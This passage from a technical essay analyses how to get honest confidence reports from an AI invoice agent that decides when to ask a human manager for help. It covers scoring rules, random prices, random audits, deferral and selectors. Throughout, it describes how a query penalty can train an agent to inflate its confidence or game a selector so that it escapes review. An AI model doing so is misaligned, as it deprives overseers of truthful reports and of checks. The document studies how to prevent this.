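Lovén and Tarkoma derived their results mathematically and didn't train any models to test them. Wang and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that training would produce such precise exaggeration. An agent that nearly always reports 0.90 or 0.95 would rarely try 0.9945, so it would keep being penalized for queries without learning that a higher report avoids them.

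The threshold might also have to change during training. An agent that starts out honest would need a threshold near 0.9, then the higher one once it has learned to exaggerate. If the manager raised the threshold too early, she would get far too many messages.

Accuracy payments also depend on someone finding out whether the agent was right. The manager's answer shows this when the agent asks for help, but somebody has to check when the agent acts without asking. If unnoticed errors count as successes, the payment rewards the agent for reporting confidence that matches its recorded success rate, which is higher than its true one.

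### An unknown stake

The threshold also depends on g, which may not equal the query price. A reward model that likes confident wording or finished tasks would make acting without asking worth more than 0.2. The next table shows the belief above which the agent would act if the manager set her threshold for a stake of 0.2 and the real stake was different:

| Real stake (g) | Brier score, b = 80, threshold 0.95 | Logarithmic score, b = 1, threshold 0.9945 |
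|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

A larger weight on accuracy makes a wrong guess about the stake less harmful. Boutilier proves a general version of this for experts whose interests the decision-maker knows only approximately. He bounds how far the expert will misreport and how much the decision-maker loses as a result. Both bounds depend on how uncertain she is about the expert's interests and on how sharply the score penalizes small errors. He adds that the penalty needs to be sharp only near the reports where the decision changes.

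The same uncertainty affects refunds of the query price. If the refund is 0.02 too small and the Brier weight is 1, an agent with the ordinary threshold of 0.9 will still exaggerate whenever its belief is above 0.76.

The manager can roughly estimate the agent's real stake from its reports. If the agent responds as the theory predicts, it reports honestly up to the belief at which exaggerating becomes worthwhile, then jumps to reporting the threshold. With a Brier weight of 80 and a threshold of 0.95, she should see no reports between 0.90 and 0.95. If the gap starts at 0.88 instead, the agent's stake is about 0.4, and she should raise the threshold to 0.97. If there is no gap, the agent isn't responding to the threshold as the calculation assumes.

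## Can random prices or random audits remove the reason to overstate?

With a fixed ask threshold, the invoice agent can avoid the query price by slightly overstating its confidence. Developers can remove that advantage by drawing the price at random after the agent reports its confidence, or by picking invoices at random for the manager to check and rewarding the agent only on those. Random prices sometimes let the agent act on invoices it doubts, and random audits send the manager some extra messages.

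### Drawing the price at random

Suppose the agent reports its confidence r, and a computer then draws a query price x, with every value from 0 to 2 equally likely. A wrong action is worth 2 less than a right one, so if the report is accurate, acting alone has an expected loss of 2(1 − r). If that loss is greater than x, the computer sends the invoice to the manager and the agent pays x. Otherwise the agent acts alone and loses 2 if it is wrong.

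The price falls below 2(1 − r) with probability 1 − r, and the agent then pays half of 2(1 − r) on average. Its expected payment is therefore (1 − r)². It acts alone with probability r and is wrong with probability 1 − p, which adds 2r(1 − p). The total expected loss is

(1 − r)² + 2r(1 − p).

As r rises, this loss changes at a rate of 2(r − p), so it falls until r reaches p and rises afterwards. An honest report, r = p, therefore gives the lowest loss, 1 − p², and any other report adds (r − p)².

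An agent with a belief of 0.6 loses 0.64 on average if it reports honestly (0.16 from paying for help and 0.48 from acting alone) and 0.73 if it reports 0.9 (0.01 and 0.72). Acting alone has an expected loss of 0.8, so the agent does better by asking at any lower price, but after reporting 0.9 it asks only when the price is below 0.2. The price falls between 0.2 and 0.8 in 30% of cases, and acting then loses the agent 0.3 more on average than asking would, which accounts for the difference of 0.09. If the agent reports too little confidence, it pays more for some answers than they are worth to it.

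Economists call this device the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure*, after the three people who published it in 1964. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents it as a list of simple choices. To measure how likely a subject thinks rain is, an experimenter asks whether she would rather have $20 if it rains or a 1% chance of $20, then repeats the question with a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. The subject names the percentage at which she would switch to the chance, and the experimenter draws one question at random and gives her what she chose. If she misstates that percentage, she can only end up with an option she likes less on some questions. Every question must have some chance of being drawn, or she has no reason to answer it truthfully.

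The invoice agent faces a similar list, with one question for each price x: would it rather get the manager's answer at that price or act alone? It answers all of them with one report. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) considers people who, like the agent, state their confidence in a decision of their own. It finds that the procedure need not distort the decision, because the expected payment rises with the chance of being right. Likewise, the agent's lowest possible loss, 1 − p², shrinks as p grows, so it gains nothing by proposing an action it thinks is wrong.

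### Every proper score is a mixture of thresholds

A random price works because each price sets a different threshold, and a false report falls on the wrong side of some of them. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Mark Schervish proved that every proper scoring rule has this same structure, a weighted sum of two-way decisions, each with its own threshold t.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. Take an agent whose belief is exactly t. Under a proper score it can't gain by moving its report slightly above t, so the small gain if it is right, times t, must equal the small loss if it is wrong, times 1 − t. Gain and loss are then in the ratio 1 − t to t, which are the terms of a bet worth taking only at beliefs above t. Raising a report from 0.6 to 0.9 means accepting every such bet between those two numbers,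 all of them bad for an agent with a belief of 0.6. If m(t) is the weight on threshold t, the expected loss from reporting r instead of p is

∫ (t − p) m(t) dt, taken from p to r.

A constant weight of 2 gives (r − p)², the Brier score's penalty. The logarithmic score's weight at threshold t is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5 and 21 at 0.95, so it needed less overall weight than the Brier score to deter overstatement at the manager's threshold of 0.9.

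On past invoices, developers already know the right action, so they can give the agent its average reward over all prices without drawing one. That average is the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues used. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also averages instead of sampling, for a model that can abstain, after training on sampled thresholds proved unstable. Sampling would be noisy for the invoice agent because reports of 0.85 and 0.95 on the same invoice earn different rewards only if the price lands between 0.1 and 0.3, which happens in one draw out of ten.

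Averaging also means the model never has to respond to a stated penalty. Moon cites a study in which one model trained to handle many penalties responded only weakly to them. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over abstention thresholds also removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

### Which prices to draw

An even spread of prices leads to large losses for the manager. When the agent's belief is 0.6, she sees the invoice only 40% of the time, though she wants to see every such invoice. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and her time is worth 0.2 per query, she loses 0.38 per invoice on average, compared with 0.18 if the agent asked exactly when its belief was below 0.9.

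She doesn't have to spread the prices evenly. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues from Schervish's theorem that the right scoring rule for someone depends on the decisions they expect to face. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply this to medical predictions. They average only over the disease rates that doctors might plausibly meet, because the logarithmic score averages over a range too wide to be useful in a clinic.

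The manager could likewise draw prices only between 0.1 and 0.3, which correspond to thresholds between 0.85 and 0.95. Between those thresholds, a false report loses ten times as much, 10(r − p)². Below 0.85, reports such as 0.60 and 0.80 earn the same because both always lead to a query. If she draws 90% of prices from the narrow range and the rest from the full range, every false report loses something, and her average loss falls to 0.20.

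### A stake the price leaves out

The agent may have some other reason to act alone, such as a reward model that likes finished tasks. Call this stake g. With prices spread evenly from 0 to 2, the expected loss becomes

(1 − r)² + 2r(1 − p) − gr,

which is lowest at r = p + g/2. As with an approval rule that rises steadily with the report, a stake of 0.2 adds 0.1, which a manager who knows g can subtract. She loses information only at the top of the scale, where every belief from 0.9 upwards produces a report of 1. To separate those beliefs, she would have to let prices run down to −0.2, so that the agent sometimes earns a reward for asking.

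If her guess for g is off by 0.1, her corrected numbers are off by 0.05. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) instead describes a mechanism that removes the stake when there are several AI agents. It uses a proper score to get honest reports from the agents about one another, then sets each agent's reward to cancel what it would privately gain.

Unnoticed errors inflate the agent's reported confidence under random prices too, and someone has to check actions that nobody would otherwise have reviewed to correct for them.

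### Checking invoices at random

An *audit* is a consultation that happens at random, whatever confidence the agent reported. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a model of supervision on this idea and called it a human in the counterfactual loop. For each decision, the system predicts what a person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. In a small random share of cases, it actually consults the person and learns from the answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes Christiano's condition that the cases be chosen after the system has decided, and in a way it cannot predict. Otherwise the system could behave well only when it expected an audit.

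Suppose developers audit 5% of invoices. The agent chooses an action and reports its confidence, and a computer then decides at random whether to audit the invoice. If it does, the manager rules on the invoice without seeing the report, and the agent earns the RLCR reward. On the other 95%, the report still decides whether the invoice goes to her, but the agent earns and loses nothing. The report can therefore affect the agent's reward only through its accuracy, so the agent does best to report honestly. If the agent asks about 20 invoices in 100, audits add about 4 messages, because the manager would have seen about 1 of the 5 audited invoices anyway.

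Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed the same arrangement for a much more dangerous system, an *oracle* that can only answer questions but might word its answers to manipulate its readers. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. In those cases, an automated system later scores the answer against the outcome with a proper scoring rule. When people do read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. Their reaction can't change its reward, so its best answer is what it would expect to happen if nobody read it.

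Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if a prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what each company would make if nobody saw the prediction. An invoice is an easier case, since the right action shouldn't depend on what the agent says about it.

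An audit reveals the right action but not the agent's belief. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models audits that expose a false report directly, so that a penalty can deter lying. The manager can't detect a lie this way, because an honest agent that reports 0.95 is still wrong one time in twenty, and a single error doesn't show that it lied. She has to rely on a score that favours honesty on average.

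### Audits on top of a query price

Developers might add audits but keep the penalty of 0.2 per query on all unaudited invoices to limit the number of queries. If nobody notices errors on those invoices, acting alone is worth 0.2 more to the agent than asking. With a share e of invoices audited, the agent loses e(r − p)² on average by misreporting, and gains (1 − e) × 0.2 on average if the false report lets it act. The ratio of gain to loss is (1 − e)/e times what it would be if both counted on every invoice.

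At e = 0.05 that ratio is 19 to 1, and the charge of 0.2 has the same effect as a charge of 3.8 would if every invoice were scored. No false report can lose the agent more than 1 on the score, so it reports at least 0.9 on every invoice, whatever its belief. The last column below gives the Brier weight that the raised threshold from the previous section would then need:

| Share audited | Stake relative to score | Brier weight needed |
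|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 80 |
| 5% | 19 | 380 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,980 |

Multiplying the score by 19 only restores the balance between the score and the charge that existed when every invoice was scored, and the agent still exaggerated its confidence under that balance. Removing the charge from unaudited invoices works better. The agent then has no incentive to ask for help less often, but it doesn't need one because the manager's threshold already determines how often it asks.

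### Forecasts that decide what happens

The incentive to misreport would return if developers also scored ordinary queries, for which the manager's answer is already available. Reports below 0.9 would earn a score every time, and reports above it only 5% of the time. An agent with a belief of 0.95 would expect 0.05 from an honest report and 0.90 from reporting 0.89, so it would ask about everything.

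Researchers met this problem in *decision markets*, where people forecast the results of several actions and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Only the chosen action produces a result, so nobody can test the forecasts about the others. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast from a single expert. Hudson (2024) retells their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expert scores −0.69 on average under the logarithmic score. If the expert claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expert scores −0.56 on average because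 the second action, though worse, is more predictable.

Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 how to restore honesty. Every action must have some chance of being taken, and the decision-maker divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Wang and Pfeiffer give the arithmetic in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). If an action has probability φ, its forecast is scored with probability φ and that score is divided by φ, so the expert's average score is the same as if the forecast were always scored. The expert no longer gains by steering the decision. In the example, the false claim about the first action would lower the expert's expected total by 0.22. The expert doesn't need to know the probabilities for this to work.

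For the invoice agent, this means multiplying the score by 20 when an audit selects a report of 0.9 or more, and leaving the score unchanged when the agent asked without an audit. An agent with a belief of 0.95 then expects 0.9025 from reporting honestly and 0.8989 from reporting 0.89. This case is simpler than a decision market in one respect, because the manager's answer shows whether the agent would have been right. Every report therefore needs some chance of leading to a question to the manager, but nobody has to let the agent act on an invoice it doubts.

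### Errors that nobody can undo

Using random prices on live invoices means the agent must sometimes act alone when it is unsure. If prices are spread evenly, it acts alone on 60% of the invoices for which its belief is 0.6, which is unacceptable if a payment can't be recovered. Hudson raises the same objection to decision markets, since people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action because a random draw selected it. Developers can avoid the problem by using random prices only in training on past invoices, where no money moves. Audits are safer in live use, as long as the manager rules before the payment goes out.

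Two alternatives let the decision-maker always choose the best action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast something she can observe whichever action she takes, such as an early indicator of the result. Hudson has two or more experts compete, and pays each for being more accurate than the others. Choosing a more predictable action helps them all equally, so none gains by steering her towards it. In Hudson's simulations, this training removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Competition wouldn't cancel the effect of a query charge, though, because each expert would still avoid the charge by exaggerating.

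### Rare audits are noisy

If the manager's office audits 5% of invoices and multiplies each audited score by 20, the average score stays the same but the variance becomes about 20 times as large. Hudson notes that the amount of training data needed grows without limit as the probabilities shrink. Detecting inflation of 0.10 takes about 125 checked outcomes, so the office would have to process about 2,500 invoices. Detecting inflation of 0.02 would take about 62,000 invoices.

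Developers can get more from each audit by sampling several reports on the same invoice and scoring them all against that audit's ruling. Every report on an unaudited invoice gets the same reward of zero, so the invoice contributes nothing to training.

Random audits still have an advantage over auditing only the cases where the agent admits doubt. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites a finding that random audits can do better than audits chosen by reported confidence when the confidence reports are miscalibrated and correlated.

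A well-designed reward also doesn't guarantee what the agent will learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that such mechanisms are built for someone whose goals are already fixed, while training shapes the agent's goals. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but this doesn't make them honest when someone asks them its worth outside the auction. An agent trained with random prices might likewise report its belief under those prices but exaggerate again in an office that uses a fixed threshold.

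### When the manager is wrong

An audit scores the agent against the manager's ruling, and she may be mistaken. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent's belief is 0.9, the chance that she agrees with its action is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so reporting 0.86 earns the most. The agent is honestly reporting the chance of agreement, and developers who know her accuracy can convert 0.86 back to 0.9. They can't do this if the agent has learned her mistakes from her past decisions. If she always overlooks a certain kind of duplicate invoice, an agent that overlooks it too will earn the top score by reporting 1.

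She may also lean towards the agent's opinion if she sees its report before ruling. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models forecasts that partly make themselves come true. Suppose the chance that she approves moves a tenth of the way from the agent's belief towards its report. By Chan's formula for the Brier score, an agent that believes the chance is 0.8 then scores best by reporting about 0.84. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring report almost never matches what the forecaster expects once the report is out. Hiding the report until she has ruled removes this incentive.

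Healy knows of no method that strictly rewards honesty about an event nobody can verify, and suspects that none exists. Some methods compare people's answers with one another instead of with the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one such method, the Bayesian market, as a promising candidate for practical use. But participants can only answer yes or no, so getting a probability to the nearest percentage point would take about 100 separate questions of the form "is the chance at least x%?".

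## Can the decision to ask be taken out of the rewarded policy?

Accuracy scores, random prices and audits are all meant to make honest reports get the highest reward. Developers can also remove the reward's direct effect on the signal that triggers a query, at least until someone trains the agent again. They can leave queries out of the objective the agent maximizes, or give the decision to a separate component trained only to predict whether the agent is right.

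### An agent that asks until it has learned

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent with a mentor who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It keeps a set of world-models, which are possible descriptions of how the world works, and updates their probabilities as it sees results. It takes the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a fixed share, such as 95%.
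2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest reward that any of these world-models predicts. It picks the plan for which this worst case is best, and calls the value of that worst case Y.
3. It draws one world-model at random, according to the probabilities, and one model of the mentor in the same way. X is the reward it would expect if that mentor acted in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, it defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever Y is 0.

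X and Y both lie between 0 and 1. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is half the amount by which X exceeds Y.

Suppose the agent is considering a new supplier's invoices. Holding them is worth 0.4 for certain, and the agent is sure that the manager would pay them. It has three world-models, in which paying is worth 0.9, 0.7 or 0.2:

| | Early | Later | Much later |
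|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that paying is worth 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Probability that paying is worth 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Probability that paying is worth 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Best worst case (Y) | 0.4, by holding | 0.7, by paying | 0.9, by paying |
| Chance of asking | 20% | 7.5% | 0% |

Early on, the agent has to include all three models for their combined probability to pass 95%. Paying could then be worth as little as 0.2, so it plans to hold. If it draws the most favourable model, X is 0.9 and it asks with probability 0.25. If it draws the middle one, it asks with probability 0.15. Once the worst model becomes unlikely enough to leave out, the agent is willing to pay on its own and has less to gain from asking the manager.

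The agent asks less often because its worst-case estimate of its own performance approaches what the mentor could achieve. There is no penalty for asking, and the agent compares plans as if it would carry them out alone, so avoiding queries doesn't make a plan look better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of asking tends to zero while the agent's performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

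The rule about Y = 0 deals with disasters. For a very wide class of disasters, one of the agent's world-models matches the real world until the disaster and predicts no reward afterwards. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps that model in its set, so any plan that causes the disaster has a worst case of 0. If every plan has a worst case of 0, the agent asks. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause such a disaster tends to zero as the share in step 1 approaches 100%.

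*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a related agent that is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn from deferring. Its chance of deferring also tends to zero.

Nobody could build the pessimistic agent for a realistic environment, because the calculations are intractable. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and it gives no figure for how many queries the agent will make.

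### How many queries are enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent whose actions each have some chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over T decisions, the agent has to do nearly as well as a mentor would. It never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers, so no reward could teach it to ask less.

Without further assumptions, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. Suppose the inputs fall into many regions, and knowing the safe action in one region is no help in the others. The agent will have no answer from its mentor in most regions and will have to guess there. In the worst case, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

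Plaut and colleagues therefore make two assumptions:

- The mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between them.
- The mentor follows a policy from a known set, and the set is simple enough that an agent could learn to predict the mentor if mistakes did no lasting harm.

Their agent predicts what the mentor would do. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the predicted action, which limits the harm from each mistake.

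The number of queries then grows more slowly than T, roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe an input. In a follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, lower the exponent to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, these exponents give the following query rates:

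| Number of features | 2024 guarantee | 2025 guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less. But they show that the guarantee is weak for anything as complicated as an invoice.

The first assumption is also hard to meet. The agent asks about invoices that look unfamiliar rather than those on which its belief is low. If a delivery was late but the agent can't see that, the invoice looks like dozens that the manager approved, so the agent pays it.

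The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It treats limiting queries and limiting lost reward as separate goals. Plaut and colleagues note that the two could be combined, but that it is unclear how to weight one against the other, which is what setting a penalty per query requires.

### A separate judge of the answer

Language models allow a simpler separation. In Terven and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the model barely responded to stated thresholds. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a second component to decide which of its answers to release.

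Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each. They trained a *selector*, an adapted copy of the same model, to predict from the question and the answer whether the answer was right. Its training penalized inaccurate probabilities and gave no reward for releasing an answer. They then fitted a correction to the selector's probabilities on 500 other questions, and the system released an answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the original model's own judgement of its answers.

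Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9%. The error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The separate results show where the gains came from, with the last column giving the highest error rate at which answering is still better than staying silent:

| Dataset and threshold | Model's own judgement: released, wrong | Selector: released, wrong | Highest worthwhile error rate |
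|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40%, 23% | 41%, 16% | 35% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1%, 0% | 21%, 11% | 15% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21%, 63% | 15%, 46% | 35% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2%, 100% | 4%, 34% | 15% |

At the lower threshold, the selector released about as many TriviaQA answers as before but chose better ones. Nearly all the extra answers came at the higher threshold, where the model had released only two answers in 2,000 when using its own judgement.

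The improvement came from the selector learning to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence score did, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779. More labelled data doesn't explain it, because Terven and colleagues also used the selector's training labels to readjust the confidence score, and this made almost no difference.

The three changes to the reinforcement learning gave no clear gain. Each helped on average, but the results varied between training runs, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

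Neither approach was reliable on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The selector still ranked answers better than the original model did (an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648), but it released so many wrong answers that never answering would have scored higher. The correction fitted on TriviaQA didn't suit the new questions. Some of the shortfall may come from the automatic grader, because a partial human review found 19 NQ-Open answers that the grader had wrongly marked as errors. A manager who moved a selector to another office would need to check its probabilities against outcomes there before trusting her threshold.

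A separate estimate can also trigger a query partway through a task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, has a small model hand over to a stronger one when its estimated chance of success falls too low. The estimate comes from signals such as how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, and Shaikh converts these to a probability using past attempts with known results. At the end of the task, the threshold is

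q − γ/L,

where q is the helper's accuracy, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from an error. For the invoice agent, this is the manager's threshold of 0.9. Earlier in the task it is higher, because handing over also saves the remaining work. Shaikh proves that a badly calibrated estimate can add only so much to the total cost, with a limit that depends on how large the miscalibration is. In a first test with two coding models, two of Shaikh's three predictions held.

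### Learning to defer

A selector assesses only the agent. If the manager sometimes makes mistakes, the system also needs an estimate of how likely she is to be right about this particular invoice. *Learning to defer* trains a model to produce that estimate along with its own answer, using examples that contain both the right answer and the expert's. When asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) points out that Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert's accuracy is fixed and known.

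Training a model to directly minimize the number of mistakes is computationally intractable, so researchers use a smoother loss. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed the usual one in 2020. It adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and uses a *softmax*, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1. Training raises the share of the right answer, and also the share of "defer" whenever the expert was right.

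Suppose the manager is right with probability h on a certain kind of invoice. Training then pulls on the answers with a total weight of 1 and on "defer" with a weight of h. Since the shares have to add up to 1, the ideal share for "defer" is

s = h/(1 + h), so h = s/(1 − s).

If the manager is right 95% of the time, the share s should be 0.487. Even if the manager is always right, s should be only 0.5. But the softmax allows any share up to 1, and a share of 0.6 would mean that the manager is right 150% of the time. Small errors in s also produce larger errors in the estimate of the manager's accuracy. If s is 0.467 instead of 0.487, the estimate falls from 0.95 to about 0.88.

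*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that a model's estimate of an expert's accuracy can exceed 1 in practice. Verma and Nalisnick trained a model to classify images into ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the rest. The model's estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

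Their remedy treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. If g is the score for deferring, the estimated chance that the expert is right is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss for this score is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ) when the expert was right and ln(1 + eᵍ) when the expert was wrong. This is the logarithmic score, so the expected loss is lowest when the estimate matches the expert's true accuracy. The calibration error was 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the softmax version with estimates above 1 cut to 1. The new loss did not reduce accuracy. Its main drawback is that the probabilities of the answers no longer add up to 1.

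Cao and colleagues trace the problem to a different cause. They prove that the estimate can exceed 1 under any loss that treats "defer" as one more answer, with or without a softmax. Only one of the answers is correct, but the expert can be right whichever answer is correct. A softmax over the answers with a separate estimate for the expert also solves the problem.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that with several experts, the usual loss lets an error about one expert affect the estimates for the others. Suppose the office has a manager who is right 95% of the time and an accountant who is right 80% of the time. If the accountant's share is too high by 0.05 and the answers' combined share is too low by the same amount, the estimate for the manager rises to 1.10, although her own share hasn't changed. The yes-or-no version keeps the estimates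 separate, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs in practice.

The distortion matters most when the manager's time has a value. Under the invoice agent's rewards, asking is worth more than 0.2 only if her probability of being right exceeds the agent's by more than 0.1. A system that estimates her probability of being right at 1.1 would send her even invoices on which the agent's belief is 0.98.

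Learning to defer also needs the expert's answer on every training example. An office has the manager's answers for past invoices, but once the agent is at work, the manager answers only when the agent asks. Saketos and colleagues studied their router partly for this reason.

### A budget instead of a price

The manager may care more about how many messages she gets than about the value of each one. She could set a budget of 20 queries per 100 invoices and have a program send her the 20 on which the agent reports the least confidence. The agent then needs no query penalty, because the budget already limits the messages. Raising all its confidence reports by the same amount would not change which invoices she receives, since only the order of the reports matters.

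A fixed budget works badly when the number of hard invoices varies. If 40 of the 100 are doubtful, a budget of 20 questions leaves half of them unchecked, and paying an invoice when the agent's belief is 0.6 is worth 0.6 less than asking about it. If only five are doubtful, the manager also sees 15 that the agent could have handled, and asking about an invoice at 0.97 is worth 0.14 less than paying it. A budget suits a manager whose time is strictly limited, but a penalty per question works better for one who can take more questions on days with many doubtful invoices.

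The budget removes the incentive to exaggerate only if developers also drop the charge. Suppose they keep a charge of 0.2 and reward each invoice separately. The total charge per 100 invoices is always 4, but reporting higher confidence on one invoice still moves the charge to another, so training can reinforce exaggeration.

A budget can also cover several agents that share one human. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records or do other work, even while a question is waiting. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A central controller decides which agents ask and whose question comes first. The controller's plan includes penalties for interruptions, answers and delays, but no agent is trained to avoid them.

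Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Suppose the missing fact has a 50% chance of being in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.25, the second with probability 0.17 if the first fails, and the third with probability 0.10 if both fail. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because it can continue that work while it waits for an answer.

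Wang and colleagues prove that the controller can't always find the best order by giving each agent a priority based only on its own situation, because which question should come first depends on all the others waiting. Their method accounts for how each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the minimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. But the simulations gave the controller each search's true chance of success. If it had to rely on the agents' estimates instead, those would again need to be honest.

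### When training resumes

All these designs protect the trigger only if developers don't train the agent further, or train it on rewards that don't depend on the trigger. Suppose they put a selector with a threshold of 0.9 in front of the invoice agent, then train the agent further with a penalty of 0.6 per query. The agent no longer reports a confidence, but the selector reads a short justification that the agent writes for each action. As before, with that penalty the agent gains by acting alone whenever its belief is above 0.7. On those invoices, training will reinforce justifications that get a high score from the selector, whether or not they make the action more likely to be right. Only a penalty that matches the share of errors people notice would remove the incentive.

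How much the agent can influence the signal depends on the type of signal. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained saw only a question and a brief answer, which leaves little room for persuasion. A distance rule is harder to influence if it uses the original invoice than if it uses the agent's summary, which can make an unusual invoice look ordinary. Next-word probabilities and probes depend on the agent's internal activity, which training changes directly.

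Developers can avoid much of this by training on past invoices for which they know the manager's ruling. They can reward the agent for the action it proposes on every invoice, including those the trigger would have sent to the manager, without penalizing queries. The trigger then has no effect on the reward. Training will still change the agent's answers, though, and a selector fitted to the old answers may misclassify them. Developers would need to refit it using fresh outcomes, including some from random audits.

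The developers would also have to be careful about how they choose between trained agents. Suppose they train ten copies without penalizing queries and keep the one that asks least. Some copies will ask less because they have learned more, but others will ask less because the selector happens to overrate their answers. Unless the developers also check the actions each copy took without asking, they may pick an overrated copy, even though training never rewarded it for avoiding queries.
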